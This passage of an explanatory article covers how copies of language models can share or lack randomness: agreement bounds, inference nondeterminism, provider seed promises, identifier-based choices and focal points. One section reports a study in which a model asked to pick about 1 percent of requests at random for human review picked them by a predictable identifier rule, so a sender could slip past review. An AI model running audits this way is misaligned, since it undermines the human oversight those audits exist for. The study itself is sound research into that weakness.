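One version of the protocol, weighted MinHash, can be pictured as a game of darts. The board shows a bar chart of each copy's probabilities, one laid over the other. The seed determines a series of random throws, and each copy chooses the option whose bar in its own chart is hit first. The two charts overlap in an area of 1 − d and together cover an area of 1 + d, so the first dart to hit either chart lands in the overlap with probability (1 − d)/(1 + d). When it does, both copies choose the same option. They may still agree if it lands outside the overlap, so this is the minimum probability of agreement. Daliri and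 colleagues prove that Gumbel-max produces agreement at least as often as this method for every pair of distributions. In the example with red, blue and green, both methods produce agreement 88 percent of the time.

Bavarian and colleagues prove that no protocol has a better worst case. Daliri and colleagues give a shorter proof for distances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose simplest case uses only three tokens. One copy picks red or blue with equal probability, another red or green, and a third blue or green. Any two of these distributions are 1/2 apart. For any given seed, the three copies can't all pick the same token, since each token is unavailable to one of them, so at most one of the three pairs can agree. Averaged over seeds, at least one pair therefore agrees at most 1/3 of the time, which is what the formula gives for d = 1/2.

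The bound concerns distributions chosen to be difficult, and real ones are usually easier. Daliri and colleagues compared next-token probabilities from two of Google's Gemma models, with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, and drew 20,000 samples for each pair of distributions. With shared Gumbel noise, the two models' choices often matched at a rate close to the maximum of 1 − d. Two copies of one model with similar prompts should usually have closer distributions than these two models, though a single word such as "leader" in one prompt could still completely change a particular token's probabilities.

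### Disagreement over a long answer

Agreement of 88 percent on one token is good if the copies write only one token. If they write ten, with the same odds each time, the probability that they agree on all ten is 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28.

Most tokens in real text are much easier to agree on, because the grammar or the subject leaves the model little choice. But reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they act. If the copies' chance of splitting is the same at every token, the chance that their texts are still identical is:

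| Chance of splitting per token | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

After a split, the shared seed loses most of its effect. The copies have different contexts, so their probability distributions may differ widely. Also, if one copy takes 1,204 tokens to reach its decision and the other takes 1,251, they use different random numbers for it, even if both assign the same probabilities to the options at that point.

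Suppose two copies reason for 1,000 tokens and then say heads or tails, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of diverging at each token. They never diverge in 37 percent of cases, so they match in all of those. If their picks after diverging are like independent fair flips, they also match in half of the remaining cases. They therefore match about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they flipped separate coins and 100 percent if they used the seed directly to choose.

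A split matters less when the task has one right answer, because two differently worded calculations can still reach the same sum. But a seed is usually used to make an arbitrary pick, which has no right answer for the copies to converge on after they split.

### Same seed, same prompt, different text

Even two copies with the same prompt and seed may make different choices, because the model's probabilities aren't perfectly repeatable. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

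Servers process users' requests in batches, and the software picks the fastest way to do the sums for each batch size. Zhao and colleagues explain that the software might add four numbers from left to right in a large batch, but split them into two pairs in a small one to keep more of the processor busy. So a copy's probabilities can depend slightly on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

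*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, measured the effect. The lab sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where sampling plays no part, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time.

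The lab fixed this by rewriting the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix, compared with 26 seconds normally.

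The test at temperature 0 shows that a seed alone can't guarantee identical text. Hydari and Iqbal likewise distinguish the seed, which controls the randomness of sampling, from batch-invariant serving, which controls the arithmetic. When copies sample, small arithmetic errors shift the token distribution as slightly different prompts would. An error that moves the distribution by d = 0.001 could make two runs choose different tokens up to once every 500 tokens, even with the best protocol.

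Servers have since added both kinds of control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the open-source server SGLang that combines batch-invariant arithmetic with a seed for each request. The sampler adds Gumbel noise computed from the seed with a hash function, so the noise doesn't depend on other requests. In 50 trials of each test, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for the same input, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode was about 34 percent slower on average.

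Work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text the fast way, regularly checks it against a slower deterministic calculation, and goes back if the two differ. CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt on its own, then fills every later batch to the same size with dummy entries so that ordinary fast arithmetic always adds in the same order. It also ties each random number generator to a request rather than to a place in the batch, because a request that changed places could otherwise get another request's random numbers.

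CoRun processed 15 to 324 percent more text per second than batch-invariant arithmetic. In its test of seeded sampling, three large models gave the same tokens for 32 prompts whether each prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32. The outputs were at most 8 tokens long, far too short to reveal a split like the one over Feynman's birthplace. But the test also required the probabilities of the sampled tokens to match exactly, so it would have caught many errors too small to change a token.

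*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, November 2026) fixes the layout only for requests that need repeatable answers. With ordinary batching, the text stayed the same in only 52.6 percent of comparisons when the other requests changed. One version of the method raised this to 100 percent and added less than 1 percent to the running time. The guarantee covers only text generated without sampling, but Qi and colleagues note that CoRun's way of handling random number generators would extend it to seeded sampling.

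Qi and colleagues also found that batching isn't the only cause. On Nvidia's H100 processor, repeated runs of a single request diverged even with nothing else in the batch, until they turned off one attention library. In one case, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put it behind another token, and the rest of the text was different. This conflicts with Thinking Machines Lab's earlier argument that the operations in a model's normal calculation give the same result every time for the same batch.

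Tool-using copies may be affected less often. When Qi and colleagues changed the batch layout for 188 function-calling requests, the model made a different call in two of them. Although that rate of about 1 percent is low for testing a model, it is high for copies that must never take the same slot.

None of these methods ensures that a seed produces the same choice on different systems. CoRun's guarantee holds only when the weights, processor type, software version, number format and division of the model among processors are the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that changing the number or version of the processors can noticeably change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, where early rounding differences grow into different chains of thought. Two copies of one model in different data centers may therefore disagree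 even if each data center's results are repeatable.

A quick test can miss all of this. If a developer sends identical requests at the same moment to an idle server, the server may process them in the same batches with the same arithmetic. The copies could then agree during the test but disagree when the server gets busy.

### What providers promise

A developer who rents a model by the request can't choose how the server does its sums, and may not be able to set a seed either. The main providers with a seed setting describe it cautiously:

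- OpenAI now marks the seed in its older Chat Completions interface as deprecated, which means that developers should stop relying on it. The setting offers only a "best effort", with no guarantee of the same result. The documentation for the newer Responses interface, OpenAI's *Create a model response*, lists settings such as temperature but no seed.
- Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, has a seed setting in preview with the same wording. It warns that longer answers are generally less repeatable even with a seed, as the calculation for long texts would predict.
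- Google Cloud has a seed setting for its Gemini models and uses a random seed if the developer doesn't set one. LangChain, a software library for building on such models, describes the setting for Google's models as best effort too, and adds that a change of temperature can change the answer.
- Scaleway, a French cloud company, goes further. Its documentation states that two identical requests with the same seed and temperature will get the same response.

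Scaleway's promise is the only one here that would support coordination, and a developer should test it under heavy load before relying on it.

Providers also change their models and servers. OpenAI's interface returns a "system fingerprint", a code for the server setup that produced an answer, so developers can notice these changes. In an older guide, OpenAI wrote that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, and that its updates might change the fingerprint a few times a year. OpenAI has now deprecated the fingerprint as well.

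When a provider picks the seed and doesn't reveal it, the developer can't repeat the draw or give the seed to a second copy. This is harmless if the copies should act independently, but if they should coordinate, the randomness has to come from another source.

### Three places to make the draw

A developer can use a shared random number in the sampler, in the prompt or in ordinary code outside the model.

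| | Sampler's seed | Drawn number in the prompt | Draw and choice in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to match | Seed, prompt, weights and arithmetic | Number and rule | Number, rule and names of the options |
| Needs the provider's help | Yes | No | No |
| Works with different prompts | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| What becomes correlated | The whole text, until a split | Whatever the model bases on the number | Only the choice |
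| Main risk | An early split | The model ignores or misreads the number | The copies supply different options or weights |

Setting the sampler's seed is the right way to replay a run, for instance to find out why a copy deleted a file, but it works poorly for coordination. The copies have to produce the same tokens all the way up to the choice, and they can't see the seed, so they can't reason about what it will make the others do. They also can't combine it with a role index, as in the earlier method. Adding the index would make their prompts different, so their outputs would be more likely to diverge before the choice.

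Copies with identical seeds also make the same mistakes as long as they write the same text, so five of them are no better than one at checking an answer.

If the prompt includes a shared random number, the copies can word their reasoning differently and still reach the same choice. A prompt might read, "The shared coin came up heads. On heads, copy 1 transmits and copy 2 stays quiet." The developer's code makes the draw, so the provider's seed setting doesn't matter. Giving the copies the result and a simple rule works best, because a model that has to shuffle a list using a 64-bit seed could easily make an arithmetic error.

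The weak point is that the model has to follow the draw, and some models do so more reliably than others. If each copy independently does the opposite of what the draw specifies 2 percent of the time, two copies that should match will do so about 96 percent of the time. A longer chain of reasoning lowers this figure only if it makes the copies more likely to disobey the draw. A number in a shared prompt is also a public signal, so private recommendations require a separate prompt for each copy.

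If the options are fixed in advance, ordinary code can use the seed to draw one and carry it out without involving the model, so the copies always match. This design is also the easiest to check, because anyone with the seed and the rule can repeat the draw without running the model.

Sometimes the model's judgment should influence the choice. Each copy can then report how strongly it favors each option, and the code can turn these weights into an action with Gumbel-max:

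1. For each option, hash the shared seed together with the name of the decision and the name of the option, such as "round 7" and "server B". Turn the result into a number u between 0 and 1.
2. Divide −ln(u) by the weight that this copy gave the option.
3. Pick the option with the smallest result.

Because the names are hashed, the copies don't need to list the options in the same order or to have made the same number of earlier draws. They do need to spell the names identically, so the code should supply them. With the weights from the red, blue and green example, the copies would agree 88 percent of the time. They risk disagreeing once per decision, rather than once per token as they do when they rely on the sampler's seed.

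The same procedure works if each copy supplies only a shortlist and weights its options equally. In effect, the seed puts all the options in one random order, and each copy picks the option from its list that comes first in that order. The chance of agreement is the number of options on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten servers with nine in common contain eleven different servers, so the copies agree 9/11 of the time (about 82 percent). Bavarian and colleagues prove that no protocol without communication can guarantee a higher chance of agreement for lists that differ by one item.

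If 82 percent isn't enough, the developer has to make the lists the same before the draw, for example by having one program collect the copies' suggestions and merge them. That program could also make the choice and send it to the copies, so the copies wouldn't need a seed.

The developer can still let the copies reason with independent sampler seeds and use the shared number only for the final choice. The copies' errors in judging the options then stay as independent as a common model allows, while the code coordinates their actions.

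## Random sources that instances find in their prompts

A copy that has to make an arbitrary choice may base it on random-looking data in its prompt. If other copies have the same data and read it the same way, the data works as a shared seed. In September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues looked for this behavior in six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They list Slack message timestamps, GitHub issue numbers and MongoDB keys among the identifiers that working agents already receive through their tools.

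### Two rules for reading an identifier

The prompt told each agent that it belonged to a group whose members would each choose whether to participate. The group's goal was to minimize (f − q)², the loss used earlier for a fraction f that acts and a target q, such as 1/3. The agents couldn't communicate, and the prompt neither asked for random choices nor gave the size of the group. It did include a subject line about stationery and an "agent_id", a random 128-bit number written as 32 hexadecimal digits. (Hexadecimal digits run from 0 to 9 and then from a to f, which stand for 10 to 15.)

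Neither line had anything to do with the task. Even so, models that reasoned before answering often used the identifier to decide, and their choices fitted two rules:

- **Threshold rule:** divide the identifier by 2¹²⁸, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1, and participate if the fraction is below q. An identifier that begins with 382e is at about 0.22, so with a target of 1/3 the agent participates. One that begins with b482 is at about 0.71, so the agent stays out.
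- **Residue rule:** participate if the identifier is divisible by 1/q. For a target of 1/3 this means dividing by 3, which is easier than it looks, because a hexadecimal number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is.

With random identifiers, an agent that follows either rule participates about as often as it should. To tell the rules apart, the researchers chose 64 identifiers for which, at a target of 1/3, the two rules gave the same answer only half the time. They measured a rule's effect as the participation rate when the rule calls for participating minus the rate when it doesn't. The effect is 1 for a model that always follows the rule and 0 for one that ignores it.

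| Model, with reasoning | Threshold effect | Residue effect | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.80 | −0.06 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.68 | −0.05 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.11 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.31 | 0.23 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.02 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 69% |

The effects are averages over targets of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Two independent draws would have matched in 50 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the model. With reasoning turned off, Sol, Luna and Claude followed neither rule.

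Several of these models used the leading digits without being told to. When Sol and the Gemini models saw the same identifier, they made the same choice 91 to 95 percent of the time at targets from 1/5 to 1/3, compared with 53 percent for independent draws. Developers who mix models from two companies may therefore not get independent choices, though the study didn't test mixed groups.

### Groups that share an identifier or a clock

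The next experiment put the agents in groups of four with a target of 1/3. Each group was four separate calls to one model, and there were 64 groups for each combination of model and identifier type. The table gives the average loss, which can be compared with the earlier calculated values of 0.056 for independent draws and 0.111 if nobody participates.

| What each agent saw | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
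|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.076 |
| Its own random identifier | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| Its own random number | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Its own counter, from 1 to 4 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| One identifier shared by the group | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.092 |
| Its own time-stamped identifier | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.060 |

Private identifiers worked about as well as independent draws. Much of the small advantage for Sol and Gemini came from luck in which identifiers the groups received. A forecast that accounted for those identifiers had predicted losses of 0.049 and 0.046.

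With one shared identifier, 91 percent of Sol's groups and 88 percent of Gemini's were unanimous, meaning that either all the agents in a group participated or none did. Independent draws would give about 20 percent. The overall participation rate was about right, at 36 percent for Sol and 32 percent for Gemini. Luna, which mixes the two rules, was unanimous in only 33 percent of its groups.

The time-stamped identifiers failed for a different reason. They were UUIDv7s, which begin with the creation time in milliseconds, followed by mostly random digits. The identifiers in a group were all different, but every UUIDv7 created in September 2026 falls about 1/157 of the way through the range of possible values. An agent that participates whenever its identifier falls in the first third of the range will therefore participate every time. Sol's agents participated 95 percent of the time and Gemini's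 93 percent.

The variance formula for a target fraction splits the loss into parts, and the largest part differs between these failures. When Sol's groups shared an identifier, covariance between the agents' choices contributed 0.153 of the 0.211 loss, and the error in the average rate contributed only 0.0005. With time-stamped identifiers, the error in the average rate contributed 0.375 of the 0.385 loss. A developer who logs how often agents act would notice the rate error within a few rounds but miss the covariance.

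When the target is low, the date in the time stamp can determine whether nearly all agents act or almost none do. In a separate test with single agents, Sol participated in 95 percent of cases when the date put the identifier just below the target, and in 0.5 percent when the date put it just above. At a target of 1/145, nearly all agents with identifiers created on 25 September 2026 would act, while at 1/170 almost none would. Writing the same identifiers with hyphens reduced the 95 percent rate to 38 percent, so the effect depends heavily on formatting.

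### Missed chances to assign roles

With assigned roles, a group of four would lose only 0.007, as calculated earlier. The counters from 1 to 4 look like role indices and could have been used to assign those roles. For example, if every copy had participated only when its number was divisible by 3, agent 3 would have acted alone.

Sol's copies mostly mentioned remainders or divisibility in their reasoning summaries, but they didn't agree on one remainder. Agent 1 participated in 92 percent of groups, agent 2 in 2 percent, agent 3 in 100 percent and agent 4 in 34 percent. However, the prompt didn't specify that the numbers were unique or how many agents there were. Ezaki and colleagues had predicted that Sol and Gemini would treat the counters as tiny 128-bit numbers, so that nearly all agents would participate. Their predicted losses of 0.37 and 0.34 were far too high.

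Without an identifier, Gemini never participated. In its reasoning summaries, it often argued that identical agents with identical prompts will choose alike, so it is better for nobody to participate (a loss of 1/9) than for everybody to participate (a loss of 4/9). This is Hofstadter's superrational argument, except that Hofstadter had the players randomize with dice. The four agents could have reduced their loss to 0.053 by each participating at random 28 percent of the time.

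Sol randomized somewhat without an identifier, and its groups were unanimous only slightly more often than expected by chance (39 percent versus 33 percent). So identical prompts aren't enough to make copies act together. The prompt must also contain something the copies can use in their reasoning to arrive at a choice.

The random source doesn't have to be an identifier. When the prompt and the subject line were in Japanese, Sol participated more often if the length of the subject line, or the code number of its first character, was divisible by 3. A follow-up on new subject lines found a difference of 43 percentage points in participation. The effect of the first character may come from particular words, since it held for only five of the 32 color names that could open a subject line. In English, the same features made no difference.

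### Changing the label or asking for randomness

Whether a model uses a field depends partly on the field's name. Renaming "agent_id" to "record_id" cut the threshold effect from 0.84 to 0.38 for Sol and from 0.94 to 0.25 for Gemini. Sharing the identifier raised the loss by 0.17 for both models under the old name, and still raised Sol's from 0.055 to 0.149 under the new one. Gemini mostly stopped participating after the renaming, so its copies had few chances to disagree.

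When the prompt contained both a private agent_id and a shared record_id, both models relied mainly on the private one, and their losses were close to those of groups with only private identifiers. Unlike the agent in Gitton's puzzle, these copies had labels that suggested which number was shared.

To make the choices independent, the researchers added a sentence telling each agent to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. This helped, but sharing an identifier still raised the loss by 0.12 for Sol and 0.06 for Gemini, and 61 and 69 percent of their groups, respectively, were unanimous. Without any identifier, the same sentence led Sol to participate only 3 percent of the time and Gemini never. So the instruction alone didn't give the models a way to randomize. They used an identifier if they had one and otherwise defaulted to staying out.

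### A random audit that a sender could predict

The models arguably did nothing wrong in the group task, because most versions of the prompt didn't ask for random choices. In the study's second task, which did ask for them, an agent processed 1,008 customer requests under a policy of sending about 1 percent to human review, chosen at random and independently of their content. Each request came with an ordinary random identifier.

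Sol sent 9 of the 1,008 requests to review, and its choices were concentrated in two small groups, although the overall rate of 0.89 percent looks like that of a properly functioning audit. It chose 5 of the 6 requests whose identifiers were in the lowest 1 percent of the range, 4 of the 13 whose last 16 bits were in the lowest 1 percent of their own range, and none of the remaining 989. In a second batch of 1,008 requests, Sol chose 17 of the 18 with identifiers in the lowest 1 percent and none of the others. The researchers had noticed the rule about the last 16 bits only after seeing the first batch, and it did not hold in the second.

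A sender who knows the threshold rule and can choose or resubmit identifiers could keep a request from human review. The researchers illustrate the risk with 300 requests that match neither rule. Even at the highest review rate consistent with Sol's results for such requests, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 67 percent, compared with 95 percent in a true 1 percent audit. The researchers didn't test a sender who tries to avoid review.

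Extra copies of Sol wouldn't help much either, because three copies that looked at the same identifiers would pick nearly the same 1 percent of the requests. If they drew independently, they would together review almost 3 percent.

The other models instead sent too few requests to review. Luna sent 4 of the 1,008, and Claude 2 and Gemini sent none. When requests had no identifiers, or the prompt told the models not to use any field, no model chose any requests. Each of these two tests had only 384 requests, some with a target of 0.5 percent, so a true random audit would have chosen about three in the first and about four in the second at most, but choosing none in both is still unlikely to be luck.

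All four models did well when given a proper random number. When the researchers added a field called "random_draw" to each request without explaining how to use it, the models followed it in 383 of 384 answers, even when the identifier indicated the opposite choice. Calling the field "nonce" made no difference. In a larger test with 1,008 ordinary draws, each model followed the draw in at least 1,004 cases and chose all six requests whose draws were below 1 percent. Six is a small sample for judging rare selections, but this is by far the most reliable method in the study.

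Ezaki and colleagues fixed 89 predictions before collecting the data, and 21 failed. Several of the failures concern how well a rule carries over to other conditions. For example, all the models that used thresholds used them much less when the target was 1/2, and the models sent hyphenated time-stamped requests to review less often than predicted. I'd therefore be wary of relying on any particular rule to coordinate copies or predict their behavior. The models were closed and mostly had no dated versions, so a provider's update could change the rules. The groups had only four members, and each agent made a single decision about an invented request, without tools or memory. The general finding that models with no good source of randomness will look for one in the prompt seems most likely to last.

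### Strings that a model writes for itself

A model can also make its own random source. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to begin its answer with a complicated random string and then compute its choice from that string. The prompt doesn't specify a calculation.

The method helps models follow stated probabilities much more closely. When GPT-4o had to choose heads with probability 0.3 and tails with probability 0.7, it chose tails every time. With the string, its frequencies in batches of 100 were off by about 11 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 26 points to 4, about the same as a real random number generator's error in batches of that size.

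Models mostly used one of two calculations. In the simpler one, they add up the character codes, divide the sum and use the remainder. The string "k7Q" has the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. For a fair coin, the model divides by 2, gets a remainder of 1 and might call that tails. For the 30/70 coin, it can divide by 10 and choose heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 3, so it chooses tails. The other calculation, a rolling hash, multiplies each code by a different power of some base before adding, so the order of the characters also matters.

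The characters don't have to be very random for this to work. Suppose that each character's code is odd with probability 1/2 plus or minus some error dᵢ, and that the characters are independent. The error in the final coin flip is then

½ · (2d₁) · (2d₂) · … · (2dₙ)

If every code is odd 75 percent of the time, each factor is 0.5, and ten characters reduce the error to about 0.0005. In practice, longer strings help only up to a point. DeepSeek-R1 did best on a nine-way choice with strings of about 24 characters and worse with longer ones, which Misaki and Akiba attribute to arithmetic mistakes.

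A model can also waste the randomness it has written. When QwQ-32B flipped a fair coin 1,000 times, 947 of its strings began with the digit 7. This usually did no harm, but in 50 cases the model used only the first character. In 45 of those cases the string began with 7, and 43 of the 45 came out tails. Two copies that both took this shortcut would match about 91 percent of the time without sharing any random draws, because their common policy strongly favors tails.

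### What happens when copies share the string

Misaki and Akiba wanted each answer to be a separate draw, and this works because each copy uses its own random numbers to sample its string. Copies with the same prompt would usually write the same string and make the same choice if they shared a sampler seed or ran at temperature 0, however long and complicated the string was.

A developer who wants the copies to agree can put the same string in all their prompts. But the copies must also use the same calculation, which the method doesn't specify. Suppose that 80 percent of copies add up the character codes, 20 percent use one rolling hash, and the two calculations give unrelated results. Two copies use the same calculation with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and then they always match on a fair coin flip. Otherwise they match half the time, so they match 84 percent of the time overall. Rolling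 hashes with different bases, or arithmetic mistakes, would lower this rate.

Something like this happened in Luna's groups, which shared an identifier but had no settled way of reading it, and were unanimous much less often than Sol's. If the string is meant for coordination and code can't make the draw, the prompt should spell out the calculation.

### Matching without a random source

Copies can often make the same choice without a random source by picking a focal point, an option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea to explain how people coordinate when they can't talk. Many people will say 1 when asked to name the same positive number as a stranger.

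*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models with about 300 people on 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a color. One version of each question asked only for a valid answer, another rewarded matching a partner's answer, and a third rewarded giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
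|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for either | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Copies already agree more than half the time when they have no reason to, so part of their success at matching comes free. The rest comes from adjusting to the task. When models just picked a number, they chose 1 about 6 percent of the time. When they were trying to match, they chose it 79 percent of the time. (The figures for matching and differing come from models available in November 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.)

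More deliberation doesn't reliably help models coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave models two sets of multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Groups of different models did about as well as people on the first set but clearly worse on the second, where the focal answers depended more on culture. Raising GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort didn't improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse. Its reasoning grew more elaborate, but it often ended up choosing by an arbitrary habit, such as taking the first option on the list. That habit works well when all the copies see the options in the same order, but in this experiment the order varied. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or outperformed people.

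A focal point may be enough for copies that only need to agree, and it works even if nobody has given them a common number. But copies that rely on focal points, unlike copies that share a seed, will tend to choose the same option every round, and anyone with access to the same model can find out which one.

### Trying to differ

Focal points are little help when copies need to give different answers. A copy can try to avoid its partner's answer by looking for something obscure, and the models' reasoning in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment shows that many of them tried this. But the other copy reasons the same way and may well choose the same obscure answer. Results varied widely between models. When trying to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11 percent of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time, about as often as when they were trying to match.

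Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy had little effect. It raised agreement by about 2 percentage points when they were trying to match and lowered it by the same amount when they were trying to differ. Raising the temperature adds independent noise, so as expected, it helped them differ but made them worse at matching.

A better approach was to have each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Two copies that did this agreed 12 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when the same models simply tried to differ. When one copy used a list and the other just tried to differ, agreement fell to 4 percent, the same as for people. Using a list in only one copy works better because the copies' different instructions break the symmetry between them.

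In "Same Dice", a small, informal experiment from November 2026, 40 copies tried to give different numbers, but 18 gave the same one. Instances of Claude ran the experiment and published it on their own project's site.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that copies of the best models can choose different actions when a game rewards it. In the study, copies of 13 models played one-round games with a partner that the prompt described as the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst result to 1 for the best joint result, and 0 meant that the copies did as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. In games that reward matching, most models scored above 0. In the game that rewards differing, several smaller models scored below −0.5 because their copies kept choosing the same action, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

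Two copies with the same prompt and independent draws can't do this, because with k actions they choose the same one at least 1/k of the time. If every way of differing gives the same payoff, they also match 1/k of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, so their expected score can't be above 0. Something must have distinguished Luna's copies, most likely that the experiment queried them as Player 1 and Player 2. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the smaller models' failures to the lack of a player index to break the tie, but it's more likely that all the models had one and only the stronger ones used it.

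## How developers use common randomness across instances

Developers already share random numbers between instances on purpose, in training, testing and monitoring. Most of them don't simply give every copy the same seed. The instances usually share one input and differ in another:

| Use | What the instances share | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained joint policies | A public random signal | Observations and private noise |
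| Parallel exploration | All the data collected so far | Each learner's seed |
| Synchronized exploration | The rounds in which they explore | The actions they try |
| Dividing work on code | The code | A random subset of files |
| Varied answers | One random shift | A position on an evenly spaced grid |
| Fair comparison | The sampler's random numbers | The model |
| Consistent record-keeping | A random ID | The sampling rate |

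### A shared signal in trained policies

Developers can train a team of agents by first training a "teacher" network, which controls all the agents at once, on recordings of past teamwork. They then train a small "student" network for each agent to copy the teacher's choices for that agent. The teacher receives all the information, including all the random noise that goes into a joint choice, while each student receives only its own observation and its own share of the noise.

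*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* demonstrates the problem with a spreading game called XOR. Two agents each output −1 or +1, and the recordings contain only the pairs (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), equally often. Students that copy the right individual frequencies but each draw their own random noise succeed half the time. A badly trained teacher makes this worse because it sometimes averages the two valid pairs and outputs (0, 0). If it does so with probability m, the students succeed with probability (1 − m)²/2, which is 32 percent for m = 0.2.

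The paper's method, MoSDOT, deals with the averaging before the teacher trains. It groups the recorded joint actions into a finite list of patterns and assigns each region of the noise to one pattern. A second version also splits the noise into a private part for each agent and a public part that all the agents reconstruct from a common seed at every step. One public bit is enough for XOR because it can select one of the two valid pairs, as the coin did in the one-channel game.

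More generally, suppose the target behavior is a mixture of K patterns and the agents act independently within each pattern. The public signal then needs at most K values, which take log₂ K bits, rounded up. For "exactly one of twenty agents acts", K is 20 and the signal takes 5 bits. Each agent needs its own pattern, because if two agents each sometimes acted independently within the same pattern, both would sometimes act together. Five fair coin flips can't give every agent an exactly equal chance, since they have 32 equally likely results and 32 isn't divisible by 20. A longer seed makes the imbalance negligible.

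In the XOR experiment, MoSDOT's students still mixed outputs from the two valid pairs when they drew separate noise. With the public signal, their outputs concentrated on the valid pairs. The teacher was the same in both cases, so the signal accounts for the difference. The paper plots this result without giving a success rate.

Its larger benchmarks test only students without the public signal. MoSDOT averaged 16.7 points on a set of StarCraft battles, compared with 15.6 for the best earlier methods, and 82.6 against 65.8 on a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. On a newer set of StarCraft battles, it scored 11.9, below the best earlier method's 14.0. These scores measure the effect of the better teacher, so they don't show whether a shared signal helps in complex tasks.

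Agents that can send messages can also use a method from Patil and colleagues, in which each agent draws a private number and announces it. Each agent then ignores teammates with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number considers only the task, while the one with the lowest also considers all its teammates. A policy trained on teams of four also worked for teams of two to eight, but one trained on the spreading game with two players and three options failed when a third player joined.

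In that method the agents draw new random numbers at every step. A team can also draw once, before the task begins, and follow one joint plan to the end. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025) notes that choosing a joint plan at random this way also requires common randomness. Research on exploration shows that drawing only once has an advantage when a plan takes many steps to produce results.

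### Exploring in parallel

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, so they have to try some actions whose value they don't yet know. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, study many learners that explore the same unknown environment at once and pool their data. They argue that the learners in such a group must respond to new data, stick with a plan long enough to learn from it, and explore different things.

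Their method, seed sampling, gives each learner its own random seed, which it keeps throughout the task. At every step, the learner combines its seed with the pooled data to form a guess about the environment, and acts as if the guess were true. In a simple case, the guess about a route's value is

guess = m + s · z

where m is the group's current estimate, s is the uncertainty of that estimate (its standard deviation) and z is the learner's seed, drawn from a standard normal distribution. If m is 10 and s is 3, a learner with z = 1 values the route at 13 and tries it, while one with z = −1 values it at 7 and looks elsewhere. Once the group has more data, m might be 11 and s only 0.5. The two learners then value the route at 11.5 and 10.5, so they mostly agree.

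One example shows what goes wrong without fixed seeds. Learners start in the middle of a row of 100 positions. One end has a large reward and the other an equally large penalty, but the learners don't know which is which. A learner with a fixed seed picks a direction and keeps going, and the first one to reach an end shows all the others where the reward is. Learners that make a new random guess at every step keep turning around, so each has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching an end in its 150 steps.

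In the second example, each learner chooses one of ten paths with unknown rewards at the end. A common deterministic method treats every option as if it were as good as the data allow, so all the learners pick the most uncertain path and move on to the next only after enough of them have finished the first. Regret is the reward a learner loses by not knowing the best choice from the start. The deterministic method needed 100,000 learners to get average regret as low as seed sampling did with 100.

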